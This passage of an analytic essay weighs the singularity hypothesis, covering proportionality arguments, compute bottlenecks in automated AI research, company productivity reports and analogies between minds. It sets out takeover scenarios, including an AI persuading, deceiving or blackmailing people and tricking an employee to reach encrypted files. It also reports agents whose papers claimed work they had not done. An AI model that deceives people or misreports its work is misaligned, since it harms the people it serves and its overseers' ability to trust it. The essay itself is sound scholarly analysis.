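Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis in only a few sentences. He suggests that a 10% increase in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to an increase of much more than 10% in the next generation. His evidence is that Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing's work led to the computer while the average person designed nothing of importance.

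Thorstad first objects that one example cannot support a claim about a whole curve. Even if Turing's talents had a disproportionate effect in the 1930s and 1940s, greater talent might not have such an effect after fifty rounds of improvement. Turing also worked at the beginning of computing, when discoveries were easiest. This objection succeeds, because Chalmers estimated p in the growth equation at a single point, where it was likely to be highest, and assumed that it stays the same.

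The second objection is that Chalmers equivocates between intelligence and the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad argues that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, yet could not have designed a computer. Walsh had made a similar complaint, that the argument confused being intelligent at a task with being able to improve one's intelligence at it. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh, quotes this complaint.

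This is a good objection to the Turing example but not to Chalmers's argument as a whole. Chalmers anticipated it in the same paper by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". In this version, machines need only some ability that helps them build successors with more of the same ability, and he suggests programming as an example. If better programmers can write programs that program better still, programming ability could grow explosively whether or not it amounts to intelligence. The objection also fails against Good's argument, because he defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including design.

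Thorstad replies that the Turing example still fails if it is only about design, because it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything, and Turing was probably far better at design than an average person. He is right on both points, so Chalmers's restated argument is free of equivocation but has almost no evidence behind it. Researchers can now gather some evidence from language models, which, unlike Turing's machines, can write the code used to build their successors.

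The restatement is also limited, because an explosion in programming ability would not necessarily extend to scientific judgement, political skill or wisdom. Chalmers recognises this and requires the self-improving ability to be correlated with the others that people care about. Such correlations are common in humans but may not hold in machines. METR found that models that could finish a week of programming failed to design a useful test. The equivocation that Thorstad noticed therefore becomes a factual question about whether these abilities improve together, which Chalmers leaves open.

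### Replies to the recent critics

Defenders of the hypothesis have moved towards more modest claims. An online post, *rebooting the singularity*, announces a paper, written with Tom Davidson, that answers recent sceptics with philosophical and empirical arguments. The paper argues that people should take the hypothesis more seriously than many have lately. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that AI systems could plausibly improve themselves enough in a short time to matter for safety.

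These conclusions are compatible with much of what Thorstad says. He disputes the prediction of a long period of accelerating growth that ends with machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, and he allows that diminishing returns may not do much to prevent modest progress beyond present knowledge. A tenfold acceleration that ended after two years would not be a singularity in his sense, but it could still produce twenty years' worth of progress.

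### Superintelligence without an explosion

Even if the proportionality thesis is false, machines may still become superintelligent. Suppose again that intelligence initially grows at 10% a year, but with p = 0.5, so that each doubling takes longer than the last. Intelligence would still grow tenfold in 43 years and a hundredfold in 180. If superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase, 180 years is too long for Chalmers's third premise, but it is a very short time in human history. Diminishing returns would prevent superintelligence only if they made growth stop, or nearly stop, below that level.

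Machines could also gain a great deal from speed alone. Chalmers imagines a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses over five years. Five years is about 160 million seconds, so this being would be 160 million times as fast as the project. He thinks it would come close to superintelligence even if its reasoning were no better than a human's. Physical experiments would limit what it could achieve, because it could not make chemical reactions or building projects run that much faster. But it could do an enormous amount of mathematics or programming.

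Even if each generation of machines added little to the design of the next, human researchers could still find better methods and companies could still buy more chips, as they did before AI could help. Someone who concludes that superintelligence will not arrive because there will be no intelligence explosion is denying the antecedent.

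## Automated AI research with limited computing power

Good's argument starts from a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. The version that economists and AI companies now discuss needs only AI systems that can do AI research. In this version, each generation of systems improves the software of the next, which then does better research, even if nobody adds more chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call this a software-driven intelligence explosion. They focus on software because a company can deploy a better model almost immediately, while new chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

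The number of automated researchers could be enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they treat as a researcher's working day. Dividing one by the other gives

10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

or 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's models.

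But researchers also have to test their ideas, and experiments use chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. With 20 million automated researchers and no additional chips, a company could think of far more ideas but might not be able to test many more of them. Automated researchers also run on chips that could otherwise run experiments.

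### The bottleneck rule

If nobody can speed up one part of a process, that part limits the whole. Suppose that nine-tenths of the time in a research project goes on thinking and programming, and one-tenth on waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking and programming s times as fast, the project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s)

If thinking and programming take 90% of a project's time, making them 10 times as fast makes the whole project 5.3 times as fast. Even if they become instantaneous, the project runs only ten times as fast, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

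The rule assumes that the project needs the same experiments however good the researchers are. In practice, better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully or learn as much from smaller ones. Economists describe how far one input can replace another with a production function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one:

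F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the effective research effort, K is the compute available for research, L is research labour (human or artificial), and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

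The table shows the research effort when compute stays at 1 and both inputs have equal weight.

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 7.5 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 32 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Ceiling | 2 | 512 | None | None |

With an elasticity of 0.5, research effort never exceeds 2, however much labour the company adds, but with an elasticity of 2, ten thousand units of labour raise it to about 2,550. The bottleneck rule is the same formula with an elasticity of 0.5 and a weight of one-tenth on compute.

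An elasticity below 1 always produces a ceiling, but the ceiling may be very high. At an elasticity of 0.9, it is 512 times the starting level. Someone who argues that limited compute will prevent an explosion therefore has to say how low the elasticity is.

### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu combine this function with the growth equation from the previous section. If the elasticity is above 1, the earlier condition for explosive growth still applies. If it is below 1, fixed compute limits research effort, so growth can be explosive only if ideas become easier to find as they accumulate. A constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

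One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It compares compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the cost of renting chips. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, which suggests that compute and labour are good substitutes.

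In their other specification, they count experiments instead of calculations. They assume that researchers have to test ideas on AI models nearly as large as the company's best, so an experiment gets bigger whenever the best model does. Although each calculation became cheaper, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. If the companies could easily have replaced experiments with researchers, they should have spent a smaller share of their money on experiments, but they spent a larger share. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

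The disagreement is therefore about whether research on larger models needs larger experiments, and these data can't settle it. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of large experiments is constant, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the results if the true ratio never changed, but any changes could distort both of them.

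The higher estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them differently, the estimate fell from above 1 to 0.89, although they describe this result as qualitatively similar.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments, as they do with scaling laws. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, however, a fixed ability to extrapolate does not remove the bottleneck. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting what works in the largest models from ever smaller experiments.

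Tasks that only people can do are another possible bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency gains, which produce more AI research from each chip, from capability gains, which reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. If people must do a tenth of the work, efficiency gains alone can make research at most ten times as fast, because the human work still takes as long as before. Capability gains that cut the human share to a hundredth raise that limit to a hundred times. The model does not cover the computing power needed for experiments, which is left for later research, so it can't show whether automating the remaining human tasks would be enough.

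### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without any growth in human staff or compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and derive the condition

a × b × c > 1

Here a is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both roughly tripled each year, so they set a to 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and c is the number of points that better algorithms add. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points, which corresponds to a value of 6.5 for c. The remaining factor, b, is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point, and it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

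Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when nobody had conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% a point. A rise of 15% a point would have made them roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

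This conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Replacing the threefold rate alone with this one raises *a* to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7% a point, which the employees' estimate would exceed. The recent gain per point may also be higher than the average. If the first ten points had added nothing and the last six had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of those six would have added 26%. But labour is only one input to research, so making employees four times as productive raises total research effort less than fourfold.

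An acceleration could also be narrow or brief. AI might become much better at improving algorithms without improving as much at other valuable work. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, because AI will help with some parts of model development more than others. For example, if a program already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. After that, progress depends on the parts that AI has not accelerated.

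### A tenfold acceleration in 17 months

Chan and colleagues estimate what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research. In the growth model from the previous section, progress accelerates if λ, the return on additional research labour, is greater than β, the rate at which ideas become harder to find. A study of three areas of AI research put the ratio λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average its results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes 2^(−0.39), or about 76%, as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

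4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast, and a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The uncertainty is large, and for two of the three areas the 90% interval includes ratios below 1, at which progress would slow down. A λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, is also surprisingly high. Economists usually assume that duplicated work keeps λ at or below 1. Even with λ = 1 and the same ratio, however, the tenfold acceleration takes only about two years.

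Training time is a more serious difficulty. The ninth doubling would last about two weeks, but a large training run can take three months or more. Developers would have to train models much faster or keep improving existing ones without starting again. The calculation also leaves out limits on compute and data. The λ and β estimates come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have been made possible by more chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge these problems, so their 17-month figure is a conditional estimate, not a forecast.

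### What AI companies report about themselves

Most of the direct evidence comes from AI companies, and outsiders can check little of it. By Anthropic's count, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Anthropic's automation index measures the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, from research, and acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development.

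Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed from AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate. It argues that making labour forty times as fast would far more than double progress, and offers five times as a guess at what would be enough to double it.

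These positions are closer than they look, because a small disagreement about labour's share of the research process produces an eightfold disagreement about how much faster labour must become to double the overall pace. By the bottleneck rule, labour must become forty times faster if it takes up 51% of the process, and five times faster if it takes up 62.5%. METR later found, in its investigation at Anthropic, that progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed, and it attributed most of the increase to the use of AI in research.

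OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. An agent that runs for eight hours adds a day to this total even if it fails. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they can replace.

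OpenAI's other figures show that the agents still depend on people. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal part of the agents' output. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use, and names compute as one limit.

It also describes an episode that suggests compute is scarce. In August, new security rules restricted work on its Astra model, and within a week the computing power allocated to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59%. Researchers moved about 85% of the freed computing power to other models. They evidently had other experiments waiting, but this does not show how well additional researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

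### An independent test of research ability

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could answer research questions that people had recently answered but not yet published. The questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the results.

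The human graders rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing setups and running hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the agents' research judgement was poor. One planned to spend about 42 hours exploring different approaches but settled on one after five hours. Another tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. AI reviewers identified many of the same faults as the human graders, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

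Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the results. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the choice of model does not seem to explain them. Kirgis and colleagues admit they do not know how much AI development depends on open-ended research. If most of it consists of improving measurable scores, poor judgement may matter less.

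Larger tests have had similar results. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at American national laboratories supplied unpublished research directions and the conditions that a good follow-up paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 papers met all the conditions. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work that the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the records. Most of the subjects were in the natural sciences, so the results are less direct evidence about AI research. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on the organisation's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

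### From AI-written code to faster progress

The argument that AI progress is accelerating because AI writes most of the code is weak without several further premises. The share of code that AI writes does not measure how much more useful work gets done. If engineers write as much code as before and AI adds four times that amount in low-value code, AI writes 80% of the code but useful output hardly changes. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes low-value code easy to produce. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its engineers now merge about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. This suggests that AI is doing more than replacing human typing, but lines of code are a poor measure of value.

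Faster programming also does not speed up research proportionally. If programming takes 30% of a project and becomes instantaneous, the project runs only 1.43 times as fast. More research does not necessarily mean faster progress either. According to the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, research effort had to triple every year to keep algorithmic efficiency tripling. If AI only replaces the growth in research effort that used to come from hiring, progress continues at the same rate.

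When progress does accelerate, AI-written code may not be the cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, when AI still wrote very little of Anthropic's code. Epoch associates it with reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Estimates of the recent acceleration at Anthropic also depend on the starting point. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic's data show growth 1.86 times as fast after Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.28 times as fast after Opus 4.6. The same post suggests the jump may be temporary, because Claude Mythos Preview may simply have been a larger model. METR's investigation is better evidence than any of these trends because METR looked for the cause as well as the speed.

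Even if AI accelerates research, the acceleration need not sustain itself. AI could double the speed of research once without speeding it up any further. But it is equally unsound to infer from the agents' poor research judgement that AI cannot accelerate progress at all. If AI made half of the research process instantaneous and didn't help with the other half, research would still go twice as fast.

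## Comparisons with mice, chimpanzees and geniuses

Even if AI speeds up AI research, we may still have little idea what the resulting systems would be like, because nobody has met a mind far above the human level. Writers fill this gap with comparisons, suggesting that a superintelligence would be to us as we are to mice or chimpanzees, or that it would surpass Einstein by far more than Einstein surpassed everyone else. These comparisons make a superintelligent being easy to imagine, but they are reliable only to the extent that the things compared are similar.

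### As far above us as we are above a mouse

Chalmers defines superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A definition can't be false, but this one has a clear meaning only if we can compare distances in intelligence. Suppose, just for illustration, that intelligence were the number of neurons in a brain. A human has about 86 billion and a mouse about 71 million. If "as far beyond" refers to the difference, the machine would need 172 billion neurons, twice as many as a person. If it refers to the ratio, the machine would need

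86 billion × (86 billion / 71 million) ≈ 104 trillion

or about 1,200 times as many as a person. Chalmers asks for a scale that matches our intuitive judgements. But we formed those judgements on people and animals, so they are little help in measuring distances above the human level.

Some people also infer from the comparison that we could no more understand or influence a superintelligence than a mouse can understand or influence us. By the test for analogies described earlier, the size of the gap is relevant to this conclusion, but so is language. Unlike mice, people can ask for an explanation of a plan, and they can often check work they could not have done themselves, such as a mathematical proof. The analogy therefore supports the conclusion only weakly.

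### Einstein and the village idiot

In *My Childhood Role Model* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky draws intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He says the range looks this way in everyday life because we deal socially only with other people. He then draws a longer line on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end. Bostrom printed a similar picture in his 2014 book. According to the blog Slate Star Codex, if an average person is almost level with Einstein, we should not expect AI to climb from mouse to chimpanzee to human to genius at even intervals. An AI that had just caught up with the village idiot might overtake Einstein soon afterwards.

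The blog reports Yudkowsky's claim that any objective measure gives this spacing, including the number of neurons, the structure of the brain and performance on various tasks. That is too strong, because the spacing depends on the measure. Neuron counts fit the claim, since a chimpanzee has about 400 times as many neurons as a mouse, and people differ very little by comparison. But if we count published physics papers, the mouse, the chimpanzee and the village idiot all score zero and Einstein scores about 300. Einstein's brain weighed 1,230 grams, somewhat less than the average man's, so by brain weight he would rank below many village idiots.

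The history of AI does not settle the spacing either. Go programs passed from below professional level to far above it in about two years, as the picture would suggest. Chess programs were much slower. At the 37.6 Elo points a year that Thompson and colleagues measured, the climb from a casual player rated 1,000 to Kasparov's peak of about 2,850 takes

(2,850 − 1,000) / 37.6 ≈ 49 years

Language models have also taken longer than the picture suggests. GPT-4 beat most high-school students on their exams in 2023, but more than three years later AI agents still showed poor judgement in research.

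Yudkowsky's defenders can say that the line shows how much minds differ in design, not how long it takes to get from one to another. Einstein and the village idiot had nearly the same kind of brain, and AI models with similar designs also range from mediocre to excellent. This reading is reasonable, but it makes the line less useful for forecasting. If a small change in design can make an enormous difference to ability, we can't infer from the size of the change how long engineers will need to find it.

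The claim that the line extends to the right of Einstein has better support. Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the upper limit of intelligence. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer who criticised the idea of superintelligence in a 2016 talk, accepts this point. He notes that a motorcycle is faster than a cheetah, though evolution could not have produced one directly. He adds that we do not know whether the cleverest possible mind would be twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart.

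### Kelly's objection to the ladder

All these comparisons rank minds on a single scale. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that no such scale exists. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla. Nobody has a measurement that could produce this ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at most other things. Kelly thinks intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale, and concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

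His conclusion does not follow from his premise, though the premise is plausible. Suppose we score minds on memory for places, reasoning and planning. If a squirrel gets 6, 1 and 1 and a person gets 3, 5 and 5, neither is simply smarter. But a machine that gets 9, 9 and 9 is better than both on all three, and we can say so without adding up the scores. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence relies on the same kind of comparison, since it requires being much smarter than the best humans in practically every field.

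To rule out such a machine, Kelly needs the further premise that every mind involves trade-offs. He says a machine that does everything cannot do each thing as well as a specialist. He compares AI with the machines of the industrial revolution. As a group they can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but after two centuries no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

Trade-offs are strict when resources are fixed. With ten times the memory and computing power, a system can improve at many things at once, and it only has to beat humans, not the best possible specialist. It can also use specialists, as when a language model that plays chess badly runs a chess program. Chalmers argues more generally that a system that lacks an ability may still be able to build another system that has it.

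MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) gives a reason to expect abilities to improve together. Human brains did not evolve separate parts for marine engineering, particle physics and biochemistry, yet people can make submarines, particle accelerators and medicines, while mice can make none of them. People with more working memory also do better at almost all demanding mental tasks. This is good evidence that some abilities are very general in humans, but it is less clear whether they are equally general in machines. Genewein and colleagues expect the abilities of real AI systems to be uneven compared with ours, even if their average over all tasks rises smoothly.

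The psychologist Steven Pinker agrees with Kelly that intelligence is not one thing. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he calls intelligence a "contraption of gadgets", each containing knowledge about a particular kind of problem. He described the AI systems of the time as idiots savants that could hardly do anything they were not set up to do, and he knew of no project to build AGI. Both observations are out of date. One language model can now do many kinds of work, and many of the largest AI organisations now aim to build AGI.

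Kelly's objection still gives a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would surpass humans at every ability. If there were ten independent abilities and a system had a 90% chance of surpassing humans at each, its chance of surpassing us at all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. But a system that was far better than people at science and persuasion could have a great effect on the world even if it did not surpass them at everything else.

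### Chimpanzees, neurons and culture

Bostrom attributes humans' dominance over other animals to a modest advantage in general intelligence, whose effect grew as each generation built on the work of earlier ones. In the simpler, popular version of the argument, humans decide what happens to chimpanzees because humans have somewhat larger brains. If such a small difference in brain size had such large consequences, machines with more computing power than our brains might decide what happens to us.

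A method developed by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel lets researchers check part of this. It turns brain tissue into a uniform liquid, so they can count the cell nuclei in a small sample and multiply to estimate the total.

| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.4 g | 71 million | 14 million |
| Chimpanzee (estimates) | 400 g | 28 billion | 6 to 7 billion |
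| Human | 1,500 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4,600 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

The human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its weight. In rodents, larger brains have larger and more thinly spread neurons, so a rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain of about 35 kilograms. Primate brains pack neurons much more efficiently. Herculano-Houzel therefore describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain, not an exception to the rules.

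The best biological evidence for scaling suggests that evolution got from something like a chimpanzee to a human largely by adding more neurons of the same kind. But animals with more neurons are not always more capable. An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, though nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. In the cortex, humans have nearly three times as many neurons as elephants, but one count of the long-finned pilot whale found 37 billion there, more than twice the human number. How neurons are arranged and used must matter as well as how many there are.

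The step from chimpanzees to humans also does not provide a rule for AI. Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees. If developers increase a model's size and its training data equally, tripling the size takes about nine times the compute, which takes about 19 months to reach at fourfold yearly growth. If each tripling produced a leap like the one from chimpanzees to humans, AI would make such a leap about every 19 months. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, which is more than four triplings, and it was much better than GPT-2, but not by four such leaps.

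Brain size also fails to explain when humans became powerful. People had brains about as large as ours some 300,000 years ago, yet for most of the time since, they lived in small groups with simple tools. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that our success comes mainly from cumulative culture, meaning skills and knowledge that each generation learns from the last and adds to. He cites an experiment in which chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children took the same tests. On problems about space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees got about 68% right. On social problems, which included learning a solution by watching someone else, the children got about 74% right and the apes about half that.

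Henrich also describes clever people who lacked the right culture. In the 1840s, the British explorer John Franklin's two ships became trapped in ice near King William Island in the Arctic. All of the men died, although Inuit families in the region had long known how to hunt seals, build snow houses and make warm clothing. The sailors had the same kind of brains as the Inuit but lacked this knowledge and did not work it out in time. Chollet uses facts of this kind to argue that intelligence depends on its situation.

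Culture cannot be the whole explanation either. Researchers have raised chimpanzees among people and taught some of them more than a hundred signs, but no chimpanzee has learned to read a physics book or improve on a human tool. A human brain seems necessary for human culture, and culture gives people most of their power. The argument that a larger brain gave us control over chimpanzees wrongly assumes that the brain is also sufficient.

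This account has mixed implications for scaling. Language models already learn from the written part of human culture, which helps to explain how they acquired so many skills so quickly. They can get this benefit only once, and to go far beyond existing knowledge they have to add to it. Genewein and colleagues think they might do this faster than people. One AI system's proofs, programs and papers can become training data for the next, and identical systems can even share the changes training makes to their parameters. If so, the important quantity is how quickly a large group of AI systems can find and test new knowledge. More compute helps with that, but we cannot infer how much from the chimpanzee comparison.

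### From intelligence to power

Even a system that surpassed us at every kind of thinking would not automatically control anything. Pinker objects to the idea that intelligence is a "boundless continuum of potency" that can solve any problem. Kelly calls a similar mistake "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of thinking holds back progress. He argues that nobody could discover how human cells age just by reading everything already published, because the necessary experiments have not been done. Pinker quotes Naam's example of an AI that designs a faster chip for itself but still needs somebody to manufacture it, in a plant that needs enormous amounts of energy and materials from all over the world.

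Cegłowski uses examples with animals to argue that greater intelligence does not guarantee control over less intelligent creatures. Stephen Hawking, who could hardly move, could not have got an unwilling cat into a carrier, however much he knew about cats. Einstein was strong enough to try, but he would have had to use force and might still have failed. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to kill emus that were damaging farms, but gave up because the birds scattered.

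MIRI replies that people are much easier to influence than cats. A program with an internet connection could trade shares, hire freelancers, telephone people and rent more computing power. It could also pay someone to put a cat in a carrier. People act on abstract reasons, so a clever speaker can persuade, deceive or blackmail them through text alone. This is a strong reply to the cat argument, since cats are hard to control largely because nobody can make a deal with them. It also weakens Pinker's claim that an AI without human cooperation would be an "impotent brain in a vat", since people can often be paid or persuaded to cooperate.

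MIRI responds to the emu example by arguing that repeated conflicts favour the more intelligent side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. The emu conflict fits this pattern too. After the soldiers left, the Australian authorities offered a bounty on emus, and hunters claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934. But rats still live in nearly every city. Greater intelligence tends to bring more power over time, particularly when it produces better technology, but the weaker side can survive for centuries.

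Genewein and colleagues list limits that would bind even a superintelligence. Signals cannot travel faster than light, calculation takes energy, and some mathematical problems have no general method of solution. Measurements are never perfectly precise, so nobody can predict the weather or an economy indefinitely far ahead. However, an opponent may get around a limit without overcoming it. MIRI notes that all the computing power in the universe could not break a 2,048-bit encryption key by trying every possibility, but a thief who wants the encrypted files can still trick an employee into opening them. Intelligence therefore does not imply omnipotence, but these limits do not guarantee that a superintelligence would be a safe opponent.

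### From ability to a single agent

The word "being" suggests one mind with one set of plans. Cegłowski thinks this misunderstands where human ability comes from. He says Intel's best chip designers, if stranded on a desert island, would need centuries before they could make chips again, because their knowledge is useful only as part of a whole civilisation. Henrich's evidence agrees well with this.

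MIRI responds to the objection by arguing that we should imagine a data centre as villages of Einsteins rather than one colossal Einstein. These Einsteins would share every new insight at once and could copy themselves whenever they got more hardware. MIRI gives the example of a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years, which makes 100,000 visits. Britain's National Health Service handles about that many in 3.6 hours. A system that learned from a year of the service's records would have the equivalent of nearly 50,000 years of medical experience.

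The arithmetic is right, but reading about a treatment differs from giving it. If doctors gave a drug mainly to their sickest patients, the records might show that people who took it died more often, even if the drug helped. Genewein and colleagues point out more generally that watching someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make good ones. The copies may also be less useful than you would expect from their number. Human groups benefit both from dividing up the work and from having members who know different things. A thousand copies of Einstein would have plenty of time to think, but they might all overlook the same idea.

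If such a group did become superintelligent, it might still not be a being. Genewein and colleagues describe forms it could take, ranging from automated companies that might act as "group agents", with beliefs and goals that differ from those of their members, to a market in which millions of systems trade services. A market can solve problems that no trader understands, but it does not have a plan. Inferring that the whole has a single will because each member has goals is the fallacy of composition, like concluding that a crowd has one destination because every person in it is going somewhere.

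Copies of one model are more likely to act together than a crowd of strangers, because they would probably have similar goals from their training and could exchange information much faster than people can. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AI chief executive that could speak to every employee directly, without layers of managers. Millions of copies could therefore act as a single agent, but whether they do depends on how developers train and connect them, as well as on how capable they are.

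### From agency to a will to dominate

Pinker says that people who fear a robot takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and it does not determine which goal. Humans often want to dominate their rivals because natural selection is competitive, but engineers design AI systems, so the systems need not share that desire. He compares the fear of a takeover to worrying that jet planes, which fly better than eagles, will swoop down and seize our cattle. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes him as saying that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

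Pinker is right that a wish to dominate does not follow from intelligence. But if intelligence is compatible with any goal, it is also compatible with harmful or careless ones, so his premise alone is not reassuring. Bostrom accepts much the same premise, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, but draws the opposite conclusion. Pinker adds that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would understand what we meant by our instructions. It probably would, but it is possible to understand what people want and still act against their wishes, as swindlers do.

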